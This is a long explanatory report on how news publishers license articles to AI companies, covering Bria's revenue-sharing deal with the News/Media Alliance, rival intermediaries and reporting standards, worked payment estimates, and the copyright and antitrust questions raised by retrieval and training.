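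Both depend on bots identifying themselves. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 300 publishers asked Congress in September 2026 to ban "stealth" bots, which scrape sites without identifying themselves. A toll earns nothing from a company that evades it. Bria's customers have a better reason to pay because they are buying a record of where an answer came from, which they could show a regulator with more confidence than a scraped article.

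| Option | Who pays, and for what | How the price is set | Who measures use | Who bears the risk of low demand | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bria | Businesses, for evidence behind AI answers | Half of revenue, divided by attribution | Bria | Publishers and Bria | None |
| ProRata | Advertisers, for space around Gist's answers | Half of revenue, divided by attribution | ProRata | Publishers and ProRata | None |
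| Internet Licensing Collective | Yahoo, for use in Scout | Blanket fee linked to revenue, divided by type of use and credit | Not clear | Publishers and Yahoo, unless there is a minimum | Fee undisclosed |
| Factiva | Companies, for internal AI systems | Royalty per query | Factiva | Publishers and Factiva | No rate or total |
| Direct deals | AI companies, for answers and sometimes training | Private negotiation | Usually the AI company | The AI company if the fee is fixed, the publisher if it depends on use | Up to $50 million a year for News Corp from Meta |
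| Marketplaces and tolls | AI companies, for access to articles | Publisher's own terms or price | Usually the operator | Publishers | No totals from Brookings or MediaPost |

### Will the new intermediaries create a new dependence?

Bria, ProRata and TollBit are among more than a dozen intermediaries between publishers and AI developers. Brookings argues that publishers may end up relying on such companies as they once relied on Google. Google's search engine became the main source of visitors to news sites, and its later dominance of online advertising gave it power over how much publishers earned from them. Brookings expects today's contracts, prices and commissions to become hard to change once everyone is used to them.

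The Brookings commentary's main concern is a "double bind" for publishers. AI products from the largest technology companies reduce visits to news sites, which pushes publishers towards licensing, and the same companies increasingly run the licensing systems. Microsoft, for instance, has an AI assistant, a search engine and a marketplace for publishers' content. Publishers can be trapped even without exclusive contracts, because the company running a marketplace sees every transaction and so knows far more about prices than any seller. The commentary discloses that Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, which makes its criticism of them somewhat more persuasive.

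Bria doesn't fit the double bind well, since it isn't taking readers from anyone. Brookings' other warning applies directly, because most of the start-ups depend on venture capital and one of the large technology companies could buy them. A publisher that signed with a small independent company might then find that a company it had been trying to avoid owned its contract and several years of data on which stories banks find useful.

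The main argument for intermediaries is that most publishers have no alternative. Boyden told Veseling that an AI company can make one deal with a collective instead of 100,000. If ten AI companies each wanted articles from all 2,200 Alliance members, separate deals would take 22,000 negotiations. The Alliance's approach would take only ten, but publishers would still have to sign as many as 22,000 contracts, although signing a form is a small burden compared with negotiating. A collective would need to sign only ten licences, and each publisher would join once.

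A small publisher can also limit its dependence by using several intermediaries, as long as none demands exclusivity or makes it hard to leave. The Collective lets publishers work with other intermediaries and leave easily. Bria has promised the same, though its contract may not guarantee the right to leave. A nonprofit is also harder for a technology company to buy than a start-up, though one that gets all its income from Yahoo would still have an incentive to please Yahoo.

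Commissions are difficult to compare because companies charge them for different work and take them from different pools of revenue. Bria and ProRata keep 50% and Perplexity said it would keep 20%, but all three run the product that earns the money. The Collective takes its percentage only for administration, and only from what is left after Yahoo has kept most of Scout's revenue.

### SPUR's common standard for usage reports

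Publishers could switch between buyers more easily if all buyers reported use in the same way. Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) is trying to bring that about. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded it in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the New York Times and the Associated Press, according to Stanciuc. SPUR writes technical rules that licensing deals can refer to, but members make those deals themselves.

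SPUR launched its first standard in October, Stanciuc reports. It gives AI companies a common way to log each time they retrieve, cite or display an article or use it in an answer, and to report these uses to the publisher. A draft from the summer also included a stage called engagement, which covers whether a user clicked, copied or shared something or told an AI agent to act on it. To comply with the draft, an AI company would have to report these events as they happened, to a destination the publisher chose, according to Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content*.

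Suppose Bria, Factiva and Yahoo all reported in this form. The local newspaper could see that banks retrieved its story about the fee cap 300 times and their assistants cited it in 200 answers, while Scout retrieved it 2,000 times and cited it in 50. It could then tell where its reporting was cited most and compare what each buyer paid per citation. Today it would have to reconcile three sets of figures, each based on the buyer's own definition of use.

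The standard doesn't set a value for any of this. Dividing the money would still require a formula like Bria's or the Collective's. Because the AI company writes the records, a publisher would also need some right to audit them.

Adopting the standard may be harder for Bria than for a consumer search engine. A live report that someone at a particular bank had just copied a paragraph about lending penalties could reveal that the bank was worried about an investigation. Bria could probably satisfy the bank by removing its name and sending the figures monthly, but the draft standard requires an immediate record of each event. SPUR's members include some of the publishers with the most bargaining power, who may be able to insist on full reporting from the large AI companies. A local paper can't add a reporting requirement to Bria's contract, so it would benefit only if Bria adopted the standard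 for everyone.

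## How much could a publisher earn?

Most Alliance members would probably earn between nothing and a few thousand dollars a year, unless Bria's text business grows far beyond what it has shown. There is no public record of a payment under the deal, and Bria hasn't published its prices or its revenue from text. But the payment rule is simple enough to work out how much business Bria would need before a newspaper earned a useful sum.

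### The payment formula

For publisher i, the payment rule on the News/Media Alliance's licensing page comes to

payment(i) = 0.5 × R × a(i),

where R is Bria's revenue from the use of publishers' content over some period and a(i) is the publisher's attribution share for the same period.

Only the 0.5 is public. R might be everything customers pay, or what remains after deductions. If Bria first subtracts costs of C and then treats only a fraction k of the remainder as payment for content, the formula becomes

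payment(i) = 0.5 × k × (R − C) × a(i).

In the earlier example, a software firm paid Bria $20,000. After costs of $8,000 and with a k of one half, publishers received $3,000, or 15% of that payment. An editor reading the contract should look for any clause that works like C or k.

The attribution share is also ambiguous, apart from how Bria measures it. Bria could divide the money from each answer among the publishers behind that answer, or it could pool a month's money and divide it according to each publisher's share of all the answers. Suppose a bank pays 50 cents each for 1,000 answers, all based entirely on the local newspaper, and a marketing agency pays 1 cent each for 9,000 answers that don't use the newspaper. If Bria divides the money answer by answer, the newspaper gets half of the bank's $500, or $250. If Bria uses a single pool, the publishers' half of the $590 total is $295,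 and the newspaper gets 10% of that, or $29.50.

It is also unclear who else shares the money. Bria's *AI that can show its work*, the product page for Exchange, promises to pay all content providers, not just news publishers, in proportion to use. If suppliers of legal, financial and scientific text share the same pool, the newspaper would compete with whoever supplies the text of the law. A compliance officer would rather cite the statute than a news story about it, so the newspaper's share of the fee-cap answer might fall from 30% to 10%. A separate pool for news wouldn't solve this, because Bria would still have to decide how much of each customer's payment went into it.

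### From cents per answer to dollars per year

The following examples use invented prices, revenues and shares, and assume that Bria makes no deductions. If the bank pays 10 cents for the answer about the fee cap, publishers share 5 cents. With the Shapley values from the earlier example (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), articles A and B earn 1.5 cents each and article C earns 2 cents. A publisher with a 0.3 share of each of a million such answers would earn $15,000.

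But a million answers is a lot for one local newspaper. If 400 bank employees each asked the assistant ten questions a day, they would ask about a million questions in a working year. Suppose the newspaper had a 0.3 share of one answer in 500. It would earn 1.5 cents on each of 2,000 answers, or $30 a year from that bank. Fifty similar banks would bring in $1,500.

Suppose instead that Bria's yearly revenue from text reached $10 million. At 10 cents an answer, that would take 100 million answers, or about a hundred banks of this size. Publishers would share $5 million, an average of $10,000 each if 500 had joined. A publisher with a 2% share would earn $100,000, and one with a 0.02% share would earn $1,000.

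| Bria's yearly text revenue | Publishers' half | 0.02% share | 0.2% share | 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $5 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | $50 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |

The average of $10,000 is probably more than a typical publisher would get. If the second-ranked publisher earned half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the top publisher would receive about $736,000 and the one in the middle about $2,900. Actual earnings might be more even, but a national newspaper with a huge archive will surely support more answers than a weekly.

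These sums are small beside the cost of reporting. Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of The New York Times Company, said the company had spent close to $2 billion in a year on about half a million works of journalism, according to PPC Land's *New York Times journalism costs $2bn a year* (2026). That is about $4,000 per work. At 1.5 cents an answer, a work would have to be used in about 267,000 answers to cover its cost, and a local story that cost $300 would need 20,000. Licensing doesn't have to cover the full cost, because the newspaper has already paid for the story to serve its readers, but $1,500 a year won't pay for another reporter.

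### Will companies pay for licensed news?

Companies are adopting the kind of system that Bria wants to supply. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. Digiday, citing the survey, made the stronger claim that more than half of enterprises actively use agents to retrieve information for employees. But the survey covered agents of every kind, including those that write software. Adoption has very likely grown since the survey, but a company can use agents heavily without buying any news articles, because much of what its staff look up is in its own files.

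Companies' existing purchases are better evidence. Digiday reports that The Economist, the Financial Times and the Associated Press have sold content for companies' internal AI systems and regard these sales as a small but promising source of recurring income. British companies also pay through Publishers' Licensing Services to copy published work, but that money goes to publishers of all kinds, and nobody has said how much of it is for AI.

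Some demand may come from companies that discover they have been using articles without permission. Digiday cites a 2025 Copyright Clearance Center study in which only 62% of employees realised that their company's copyright policy also covered using other people's content with AI. An employer worried by that could buy a licence, or it could tell its staff to stop, which costs nothing.

Bria's *Member Overview* (2026) cites 81,000 interviews by the AI company Anthropic in which unreliability was people's biggest concern about AI. The interviews support Bria's view that people want answers they can trust, but they don't show that a bank would pay 10 cents for such an answer.

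The supply of licensed text is also growing. A British report summarised in the Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) found an established market for both training and retrieval, and forecast that the number of publishers active in it would almost double in 2026. More sellers means more competition for the same customers, though publishers often treat such figures as good news.

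Scraped text may be a bigger threat to Bria's prices. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) describes data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily, which collect material from the web and resell it to AI companies, investment firms, advertising agencies and even other publishers. It cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion. Businesses will therefore pay for current information from the web, but very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the information.

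Publishers could push those buyers towards licences by blocking bots, and Bria tells members that 79% of the world's biggest news websites already do. But some bots ignore the blocks, and the rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. A bank's lawyers might still pay well for Bria's permission and records, but a marketing agency preparing a slide deck might not care about either.

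Ten cents an answer may therefore be optimistic. Cloudflare's minimum price for AI crawlers is a tenth of a cent per page, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). In the ten-cent example, the three articles earn an average of about 1.7 cents each, or 17 times as much. The two prices aren't directly comparable, since Cloudflare's is per visit rather than per answer. Still, if competition forced Bria to charge 1 cent an answer instead of 10, the local newspaper would earn $150 a year from the fifty banks.

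### Mather's estimate of 15% to 35%

Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, is much more optimistic about the market as a whole. In November 2026 it estimated that collective licensing could earn publishers the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Guaglione reported that this market could be larger than US display advertising within three years.

Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, then applied an economic model that uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between an AI model's performance and the amount of data and computing used to train it. Weyl and Castro Fernandez explain in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* how scaling laws can help put a price on data. Developers already estimate how much a model would improve with more data, and economic theory can turn that estimate into the share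 of the model's value that comes from data. How much of each kind of text developers choose to include then suggests how to divide that share among the sources.

A percentage like Mather's could come from a simple calculation. Suppose 10% more data would make a model's services worth 2% more. If each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to revenue, as in the standard model of a competitive market, data should receive 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of revenue. If the services would be worth 3% more, data should receive 30%. Mather's own model may be more complicated, but any estimate of this kind depends heavily on how much extra data improves a model and how much customers will pay for the improvement.

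The estimate is a poor guide to what Bria will pay. Scaling laws measure how much text contributes to a model's training, whereas Bria is selling access to articles after the model is built. An article about last week's fee cap could be very useful to the bank even if it is worthless for training. Scaling laws also apply to all of a model's training data, including code and forum posts, so news publishers' share could be much smaller than the full 15% to 35%.

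Even if Mather is right about the value of the data, AI companies may not pay that much for it. A developer that can obtain the text without paying has little reason to hand over a fifth of its revenue. Veseling reports that John Boyden, of what is now the Internet Licensing Collective, spoke of a $100 billion opportunity for publishers but described compensation today as "effectively zero".

Bria's 50% is higher than Mather's range of 15% to 35%, but the percentages apply to different revenues. In the example of the software firm that resells Bria's system, publishers received at most 10% of what the banks spent, which is below Mather's range.

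### Who sets the price?

Pachal argues that publishers now have buyers but still lack the leverage to set a price. One explanation he considers, from the media writer Brian Morrissey, is that most content isn't distinctive enough. An AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe, so a cook who asks for more money loses the sale to another cook. The same applies to the nineteen newspapers that rewrote the story about the fee cap, but much less to the reporter who found the starting date, at least until the other papers copy her reporting.

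Pachal points out that the existence of the data brokers suggests Morrissey's explanation is incomplete. Businesses do pay for this material, but they pay the brokers instead of the publishers, so the publishers' weak position comes partly from their inability to keep the brokers out.

The largest deals are a poor guide to what most publishers can charge. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. If Bria earned $10 million a year from text, all its publishers together would receive a tenth of News Corp's yearly amount. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, considers the News Corp deal an exception. He told AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that people who expect licensing to save publishers are "absolutely kidding themselves". Large deals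 also seem to be slowing down, according to Pachal's *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026), though Condé Nast signed with Meta a month after he wrote that.

A Google pilot that pays publishers for their part in AI answers gives a better idea of what small publishers might get when the buyer decides how much their work contributed. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year, but small and midsize sites get less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. For a site with $2 million in advertising revenue, that would be less than $2,000. Google has far more users than Exchange is likely to have soon, though Bria could charge more per answer.

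Bria's interests are closer to publishers' than Google's are, because Bria sells their content rather than buying it for its own use. It keeps half of what customers pay, so it also gains from a higher price. But a young company may care more about signing its first customers than about how much they pay. If Bria offered a large bank a year of cheap access so that it could name the bank as a customer on its website, publishers would bear half the cost of the discount and have no say in it.

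### What joining could cost

Joining has no known fee, but the licence could cost a publisher some of its existing income. Suppose the bank pays the local newspaper $5,000 a year for a group subscription, then cancels because the bank's assistant now answers questions from the newspaper's stories. At 1.5 cents an answer, the newspaper would need about 333,000 answers a year to replace that money, compared with 2,000 across the whole bank in the earlier example.

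Bria replies that publishers can exclude customers they already serve. If that works even when another firm resells the system, the newspaper can protect the $5,000. Sales it hasn't made yet would be harder to protect. A second bank that was thinking of subscribing might buy the assistant instead, and the newspaper couldn't exclude a customer it didn't know about. It could exclude the whole banking industry, but would then lose the customers most likely to want its reporting on loan fees.

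Bria says the licence isn't exclusive, so the newspaper can still sell the same articles elsewhere if Exchange fails. But a buyer that can get the articles through Bria for a few cents at a time may refuse to pay $5,000 for them in a direct deal.

The other cost is staff time. Someone has to read the contract, choose the articles, remove news agency material and check the usage reports. If this took 20 hours in the first year at $40 an hour, it would cost $800. The publisher with a 0.02% share of the $5 million pool would have $200 left from its $1,000. No minimum payment is known, so a newspaper whose stories nobody used would lose the $800. The work should take less time in later years, so a small publisher has more reason to join if it expects Exchange to last.

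### Which publishers stand to gain most?

The Bria deal should suit publishers that are the only source for facts businesses need repeatedly, such as a trade newsletter on lending rules. If the newsletter had a 0.3 share of one in 20 of the bank's answers instead of one in 500, it would earn $750 a year from that bank and $37,500 from fifty like it. A general news site that mostly rewrites national stories would share the credit with everyone else who rewrote them. Compliance departments rarely ask questions that draw on sports reports or restaurant reviews, even popular ones.

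However, the publishers with the most useful material for banks often sell it to them already. If all fifty banks subscribed to the newsletter at $2,000 a year, the newsletter would risk $100,000 in subscriptions to earn $37,500 from licensing. It would do better to exclude the banks and license its articles only to companies it can't reach itself.

The publishers most likely to benefit are therefore those with valuable reporting and few corporate subscribers. They include local newspapers that cover courts, planning and state regulators closely, and small trade magazines that depend on advertising. Digiday also identifies local and niche titles as likely beneficiaries. Large national publishers might well earn more money from Bria, but they have more corporate subscriptions to lose and a better chance of a fixed fee elsewhere.

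## What do copyright and antitrust law require?

US copyright law lets anyone repeat the facts in a news story without paying for them, but it may require an AI company to get permission before copying the story to find those facts. Courts haven't settled that question, though a New York case that could resolve part of it was awaiting a ruling in November 2026. Publishers probably have a stronger claim over retrieval than over training. Antitrust law allows competing newspapers to license their work through one organisation, but they generally can't agree to hold out for a higher price.

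### Facts are free to use, but the wording isn't

Copyright covers expression, which for a news story means its wording and the way the writer selected and arranged the material. It doesn't cover facts, however much work went into finding them. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), when it let one publisher copy names and numbers from another's telephone directory. OpenAI relies on the same rule in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), arguing that newspapers can't stop ChatGPT from telling people who will lead the New York Philharmonic or how high the Dow has risen.

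Suppose a reporter's story about a state bill to cap loan fees begins, "Corner bakeries that borrow in a pinch will get some relief on 1 July." A bank's AI assistant can tell a compliance officer that the cap starts on 1 July, and the newspaper has no copyright claim over that sentence. The newspaper might have a claim if the assistant repeated the line about bakeries, or went through the story point by point with the same quotations in the same order.

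Summaries are harder to judge. *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) concerned a company, Comline, that sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in New York, accepted that anyone may report the facts in an article, which is why OpenAI cites the case. But Comline lost over most of its abstracts because they followed the originals so closely.

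Two New York judges have since applied this distinction to AI. Sidney Stein, who is hearing the publishers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, ruled in 2025 that a summary doesn't infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the article. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon let publishers including Condé Nast and The Atlantic go ahead with a claim against Cohere, an AI company. They say its system produces "substitutive summaries", which tell readers so much that they don't need to open the article. McMahon found that such summaries could infringe if they copied an article's structure and style as well as its facts. Cohere could still win later, on the evidence or on fair use.

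Even when an answer contains only facts, the system usually had to copy the article to write the answer. That copy needs permission unless it is fair use.

### The four fair use factors and retrieval

Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI and the publishers suing it have argued over how these factors apply to Browse, which lets ChatGPT search the web. Browse first gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's Bing, then fetches only the pages that look relevant, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

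A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. OpenAI says news articles report events and engage readers, while Browse is a research tool that extracts facts. The publishers reply that both deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation that made it harder to defend a commercial use with the same purpose as the original.

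The Copyright Office took a position close to the publishers' in its May 2025 report. It considered RAG less likely to be transformative when the system summarises news articles than when it provides links to them. The report doesn't bind judges, but its reasoning fits the bank well because the compliance officer wants to know what the new law requires, and she would read the newspaper's story for the same reason.

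The nature of the work favours OpenAI, because factual writing gets less protection than fiction. Some of the articles in the case, such as a list of sports results from July 1941, contain hardly any expression. Judges rarely give this factor much weight, though.

The publishers say the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI says that Browse takes a limited excerpt from each page, doesn't show the excerpt to the user and limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. It also says that in over 96% of the alleged instances of copying, it received only a snippet from Bing. A company that kept a newspaper's whole archive in its own index couldn't argue that it copied only excerpts. It would have to rely on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit let Google scan entire books because the public could see only small pieces of them.

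The fourth factor, market harm, is the most disputed. OpenAI's economist found that people who began using ChatGPT didn't visit the publishers' sites less often. OpenAI also cites the Google case again to argue that copyright law doesn't count a sale lost because a reader got a fact elsewhere. The publishers say the defendants have to prove there was no harm. They also cite Microsoft's internal records, which show lower click-through rates to their sites from its Copilot assistant than from ordinary Bing searches.

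Two older New York cases about services for businesses favour publishers. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge ruled against a company that sent clients excerpts from news stories on subjects they were tracking. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled against a company that recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court reasoned that Fox was losing licensing revenue because the clients were willing to pay for the service.

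Meltwater and TVEyes both gave clients the original words or footage, so an AI assistant that reports only facts has a better defence. But a bank may want to see the passage behind each claim as evidence for its regulator. An unlicensed competitor to Bria that displayed those passages would look much more like Meltwater.

OpenAI has a second defence in case the judge rejects fair use for Browse. It argues that publishers gave it an implied licence until they blocked its bot, because it had announced the bot in March 2023 and explained how to block it. A website can do this with two lines in robots.txt, a file of instructions for bots. Times employees discussed the announcement within days, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the bot. The publishers answer that copyright isn't an opt-out system, and that they had objected in other ways, such as in their terms of use. A small newspaper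 that doesn't want AI companies to use its work for free would be safer blocking their bots now, since a court could later treat its silence as permission.

Some outsiders also separate retrieval from training. In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

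### Where the cases stand

In September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers, led by The New York Times, each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He approved the filing of 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Axios expected a decision in the following months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026).

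That decision may not settle the retrieval claims. OpenAI has asked Stein to rule that Browse is fair use. The publishers have asked him to find Microsoft liable for retrieving articles and for what its answers contain, but they say the same claims against OpenAI won't be ready for judgment until he decides a separate motion for sanctions. He could also rule that training is fair use and send the retrieval claims to a jury. That would be a serious loss for the publishers, but it would leave the legal case for a retrieval licence like Bria's largely intact.

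The cases against Perplexity concern retrieval more directly, because its main product is a search engine that writes answers. Publishers had brought about six by June 2026, Tobitt reports, including suits by the Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN. In August Perplexity asked a judge to narrow CNN's suit, arguing that it isn't liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. That argument is about who does the copying, which is a separate question from fair use. If courts decided that the user does, AI companies would face less risk, but businesses whose staff type the prompts might face more. A bank in that position would have a stronger reason to buy a licence.

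The Times has also sued Brave, which makes a web browser and runs a search index. IBTimes UK's *New York Times Lawsuit Accuses Brave Browser of Scraping Paywalled Journalism* (2026) reported the suit on 3 November. The Times alleges that Brave scraped articles from behind its paywall and supplied them to AI companies through its index and API. The data brokers that compete with Bria have a business similar to Brave's, so a win for the Times could make their material more expensive or harder to get.

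### What unpaid copying could cost

A company that copies articles without permission also takes a financial risk. A publisher that registered its work in time can claim statutory damages without proving what it lost. These range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The publishers in the OpenAI litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works. If the defendants had infringed all of them and each counted as a separate work, the minimum statutory damages would be $8.1 billion.

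Damages therefore depend heavily on how the court counts works. The law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so the publisher of a newspaper issue with 100 infringed articles might receive $750 at the lowest rate instead of $75,000. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages apply per article.

A newspaper that didn't register in time can claim only its actual losses and the infringer's profits from the copying. If the bank would have paid it $30 a year through Bria, as in the earlier example, its losses would be far too small to justify a lawsuit. Since 2024 the Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates with one application. A small publisher should consider doing this whether or not it signs with Bria, because registration gives companies a reason to pay for a licence instead of waiting until the publisher demands payment.

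### The Alliance's campaign

The Alliance filed its own brief supporting the publishers in the OpenAI litigation on 30 October. ProPublica, the National Newspaper Association and the National Press Photographers Association also signed it, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*. The suits cover both retrieval and training, and the Alliance opposes unpaid use for either.

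The News/Media Alliance set out its reasoning on licensing in its August brief, which cites the Bria deal. It argues that Congress chose exclusive rights and voluntary exchange to encourage new writing, and that AI developers copy works for their expression. OpenAI answers that its models learn facts and patterns of language, which nobody owns. On the day the Alliance filed in October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday", Rijo reports. One excerpt came from the US government, which supports fair use for training. The government also warned that a licensing requirement could leave AI development to companies rich enough to pay, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

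In a letter to the Copyright Office, the News/Media Alliance (2024) called voluntary licences, including collective ones, a feasible way to meet AI developers' demand for articles. A year later, in the government's antitrust case against Google, it argued that AI search companies have to negotiate for the publishers' content they use in retrieval, while Google's search monopoly gives Google an unfair advantage.

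The Alliance has also put pressure on companies and nonprofits outside court. In April 2026 it wrote to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive AI developers use for training, on behalf of 20 publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today. It urged Common Crawl to honour the publishers' requests to remove dozens of websites' material from the archive, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In October it demanded that Meta withdraw new terms of use that the Alliance considered harmful to publishers, according to News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta* (2026).

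These efforts support the licensing programme, because few companies will pay for articles they can legally copy for free. The programme may in turn help the Alliance in court.

### Does a licence prove that unpaid use causes harm?

The Alliance cited the Bria deal in its August brief because of the fourth fair use factor, market harm, which can include lost licence fees as well as lost sales. If AI companies are willing to pay for articles, a company that takes them for free deprives publishers of a fee. Each new licence makes it harder for a defendant to argue that there is no market for licensing articles to AI companies.

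The Second Circuit accepted this kind of argument in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files, although the company could have paid through the Copyright Clearance Center. The court held that copying is less fair when there is a convenient way to pay for it. A bank whose AI system copies articles for internal use is in a similar position, particularly now that Factiva and others sell licences for this purpose.

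The usual objection to counting lost licensing fees as harm is that the argument is circular. Reviewers can normally quote a line from a novel without permission. Suppose a publisher began selling permission for $5, and a few nervous reviewers paid. The publisher could then claim lost income from everyone who didn't pay, and a use that had been free would become an infringement. To avoid this, courts count a lost fee only if the owner was entitled to charge it, but that is the question the court is trying to decide.

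The *Texaco* court tried to solve the problem by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the Second Circuit added that owners can't claim a market for transformative uses merely by selling licences for them. That case concerned small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The publisher had sought permission for the posters and failed to agree a price, but the court still found fair use.

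Courts have disagreed about how this applies to AI training. In 2025 two California judges found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. Both refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. A few months earlier, in its summary judgement in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a Delaware court had rejected a fair use defence from a start-up that used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool. The judge found that the start-up had harmed a potential market for AI training data, according to Sag (2025).

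On appeal, Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had paid a third party for material after failing to get a licence. Ross replied that there was no market because nobody else had used the summaries for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on AI training and fair use.

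The decision helps publishers less than that description suggests. Ross's tool didn't generate text and competed directly with Westlaw, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted before the ruling. The court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling also doesn't bind judges in New York.

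Stein has briefs on both sides of the question. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that robust markets for AI training licences exist and that courts should count harm to them. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), by a law professor at Emory University, argues that owners can't control markets for transformative uses, that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't establish a wider market, and that licensing the whole internet is impossible.

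Sag's point about access weakens the Bria deal as evidence. Bria's customers would be paying for searchable articles, verification scores and an audit log as well as permission to copy. A bank might pay for those features even if the law let it copy every article for free. There is also no public record of a payment under the deal, so a defendant could argue that the deal shows only that publishers want to sell. News Corp's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are much better evidence, although Sag's objection may apply to them too.

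His point about scale is more convincing for training than for retrieval. A developer that trains a model on billions of web pages can't negotiate with every owner, but one that builds a retrieval system can use whatever collection it has licensed. The Alliance's standard contract makes it cheaper to assemble such a collection.

A court's view of the licensing market will probably depend on its view of the purpose of the use. The Bria deal will matter little if a judge finds retrieval highly transformative, but it can add to the evidence of harm if she finds that retrieval serves the same purpose as the articles. The Copyright Office has taken a middle position on training. It says unpaid copying should count against fair use where licences are available to meet developers' needs, but there may be no market to harm where licensing isn't practical. The Alliance cited the Bria deal in a case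 about training, but it would be more relevant in a case about retrieval, the use it is known to cover.

### May competing publishers bargain together?

Even if publishers are entitled to payment, antitrust law limits how they can bargain for it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, so the participants can't defend it by showing that the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

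If ten newspapers agreed never to license their articles for less than 5 cents per answer, they would probably be breaking the law. The same would be true if they agreed to reject Bria's offer until it raised publishers' share to 60%. It wouldn't matter that they were small or that the AI company was much richer.

Joint licensing can be lawful, however, as the Supreme Court held in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979). BMI and another society, ASCAP, each sold blanket licences that let a broadcaster play any song in their catalogues for one fee. CBS called this price-fixing by songwriters who should have been competing. The court agreed that the songwriters had fixed a price in a literal sense, but it declined to treat the licence as automatically illegal. Thousands of separate negotiations would have been impractical, and a licence giving immediate access to millions of songs was in some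 ways a new product that no songwriter could offer alone.

The songwriters had also kept the right to license their songs individually, so CBS could have bypassed BMI and ASCAP. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit, which upheld the licence in 1980 partly because CBS hadn't shown that direct deals were impractical.

The Alliance's arrangement has some of the same protections. The News/Media Alliance says members opt in through individual contracts. The licence is reportedly non-exclusive, so a company that dislikes the Alliance's terms can approach the newspapers individually. The Alliance also cannot use the licence to organise a boycott.

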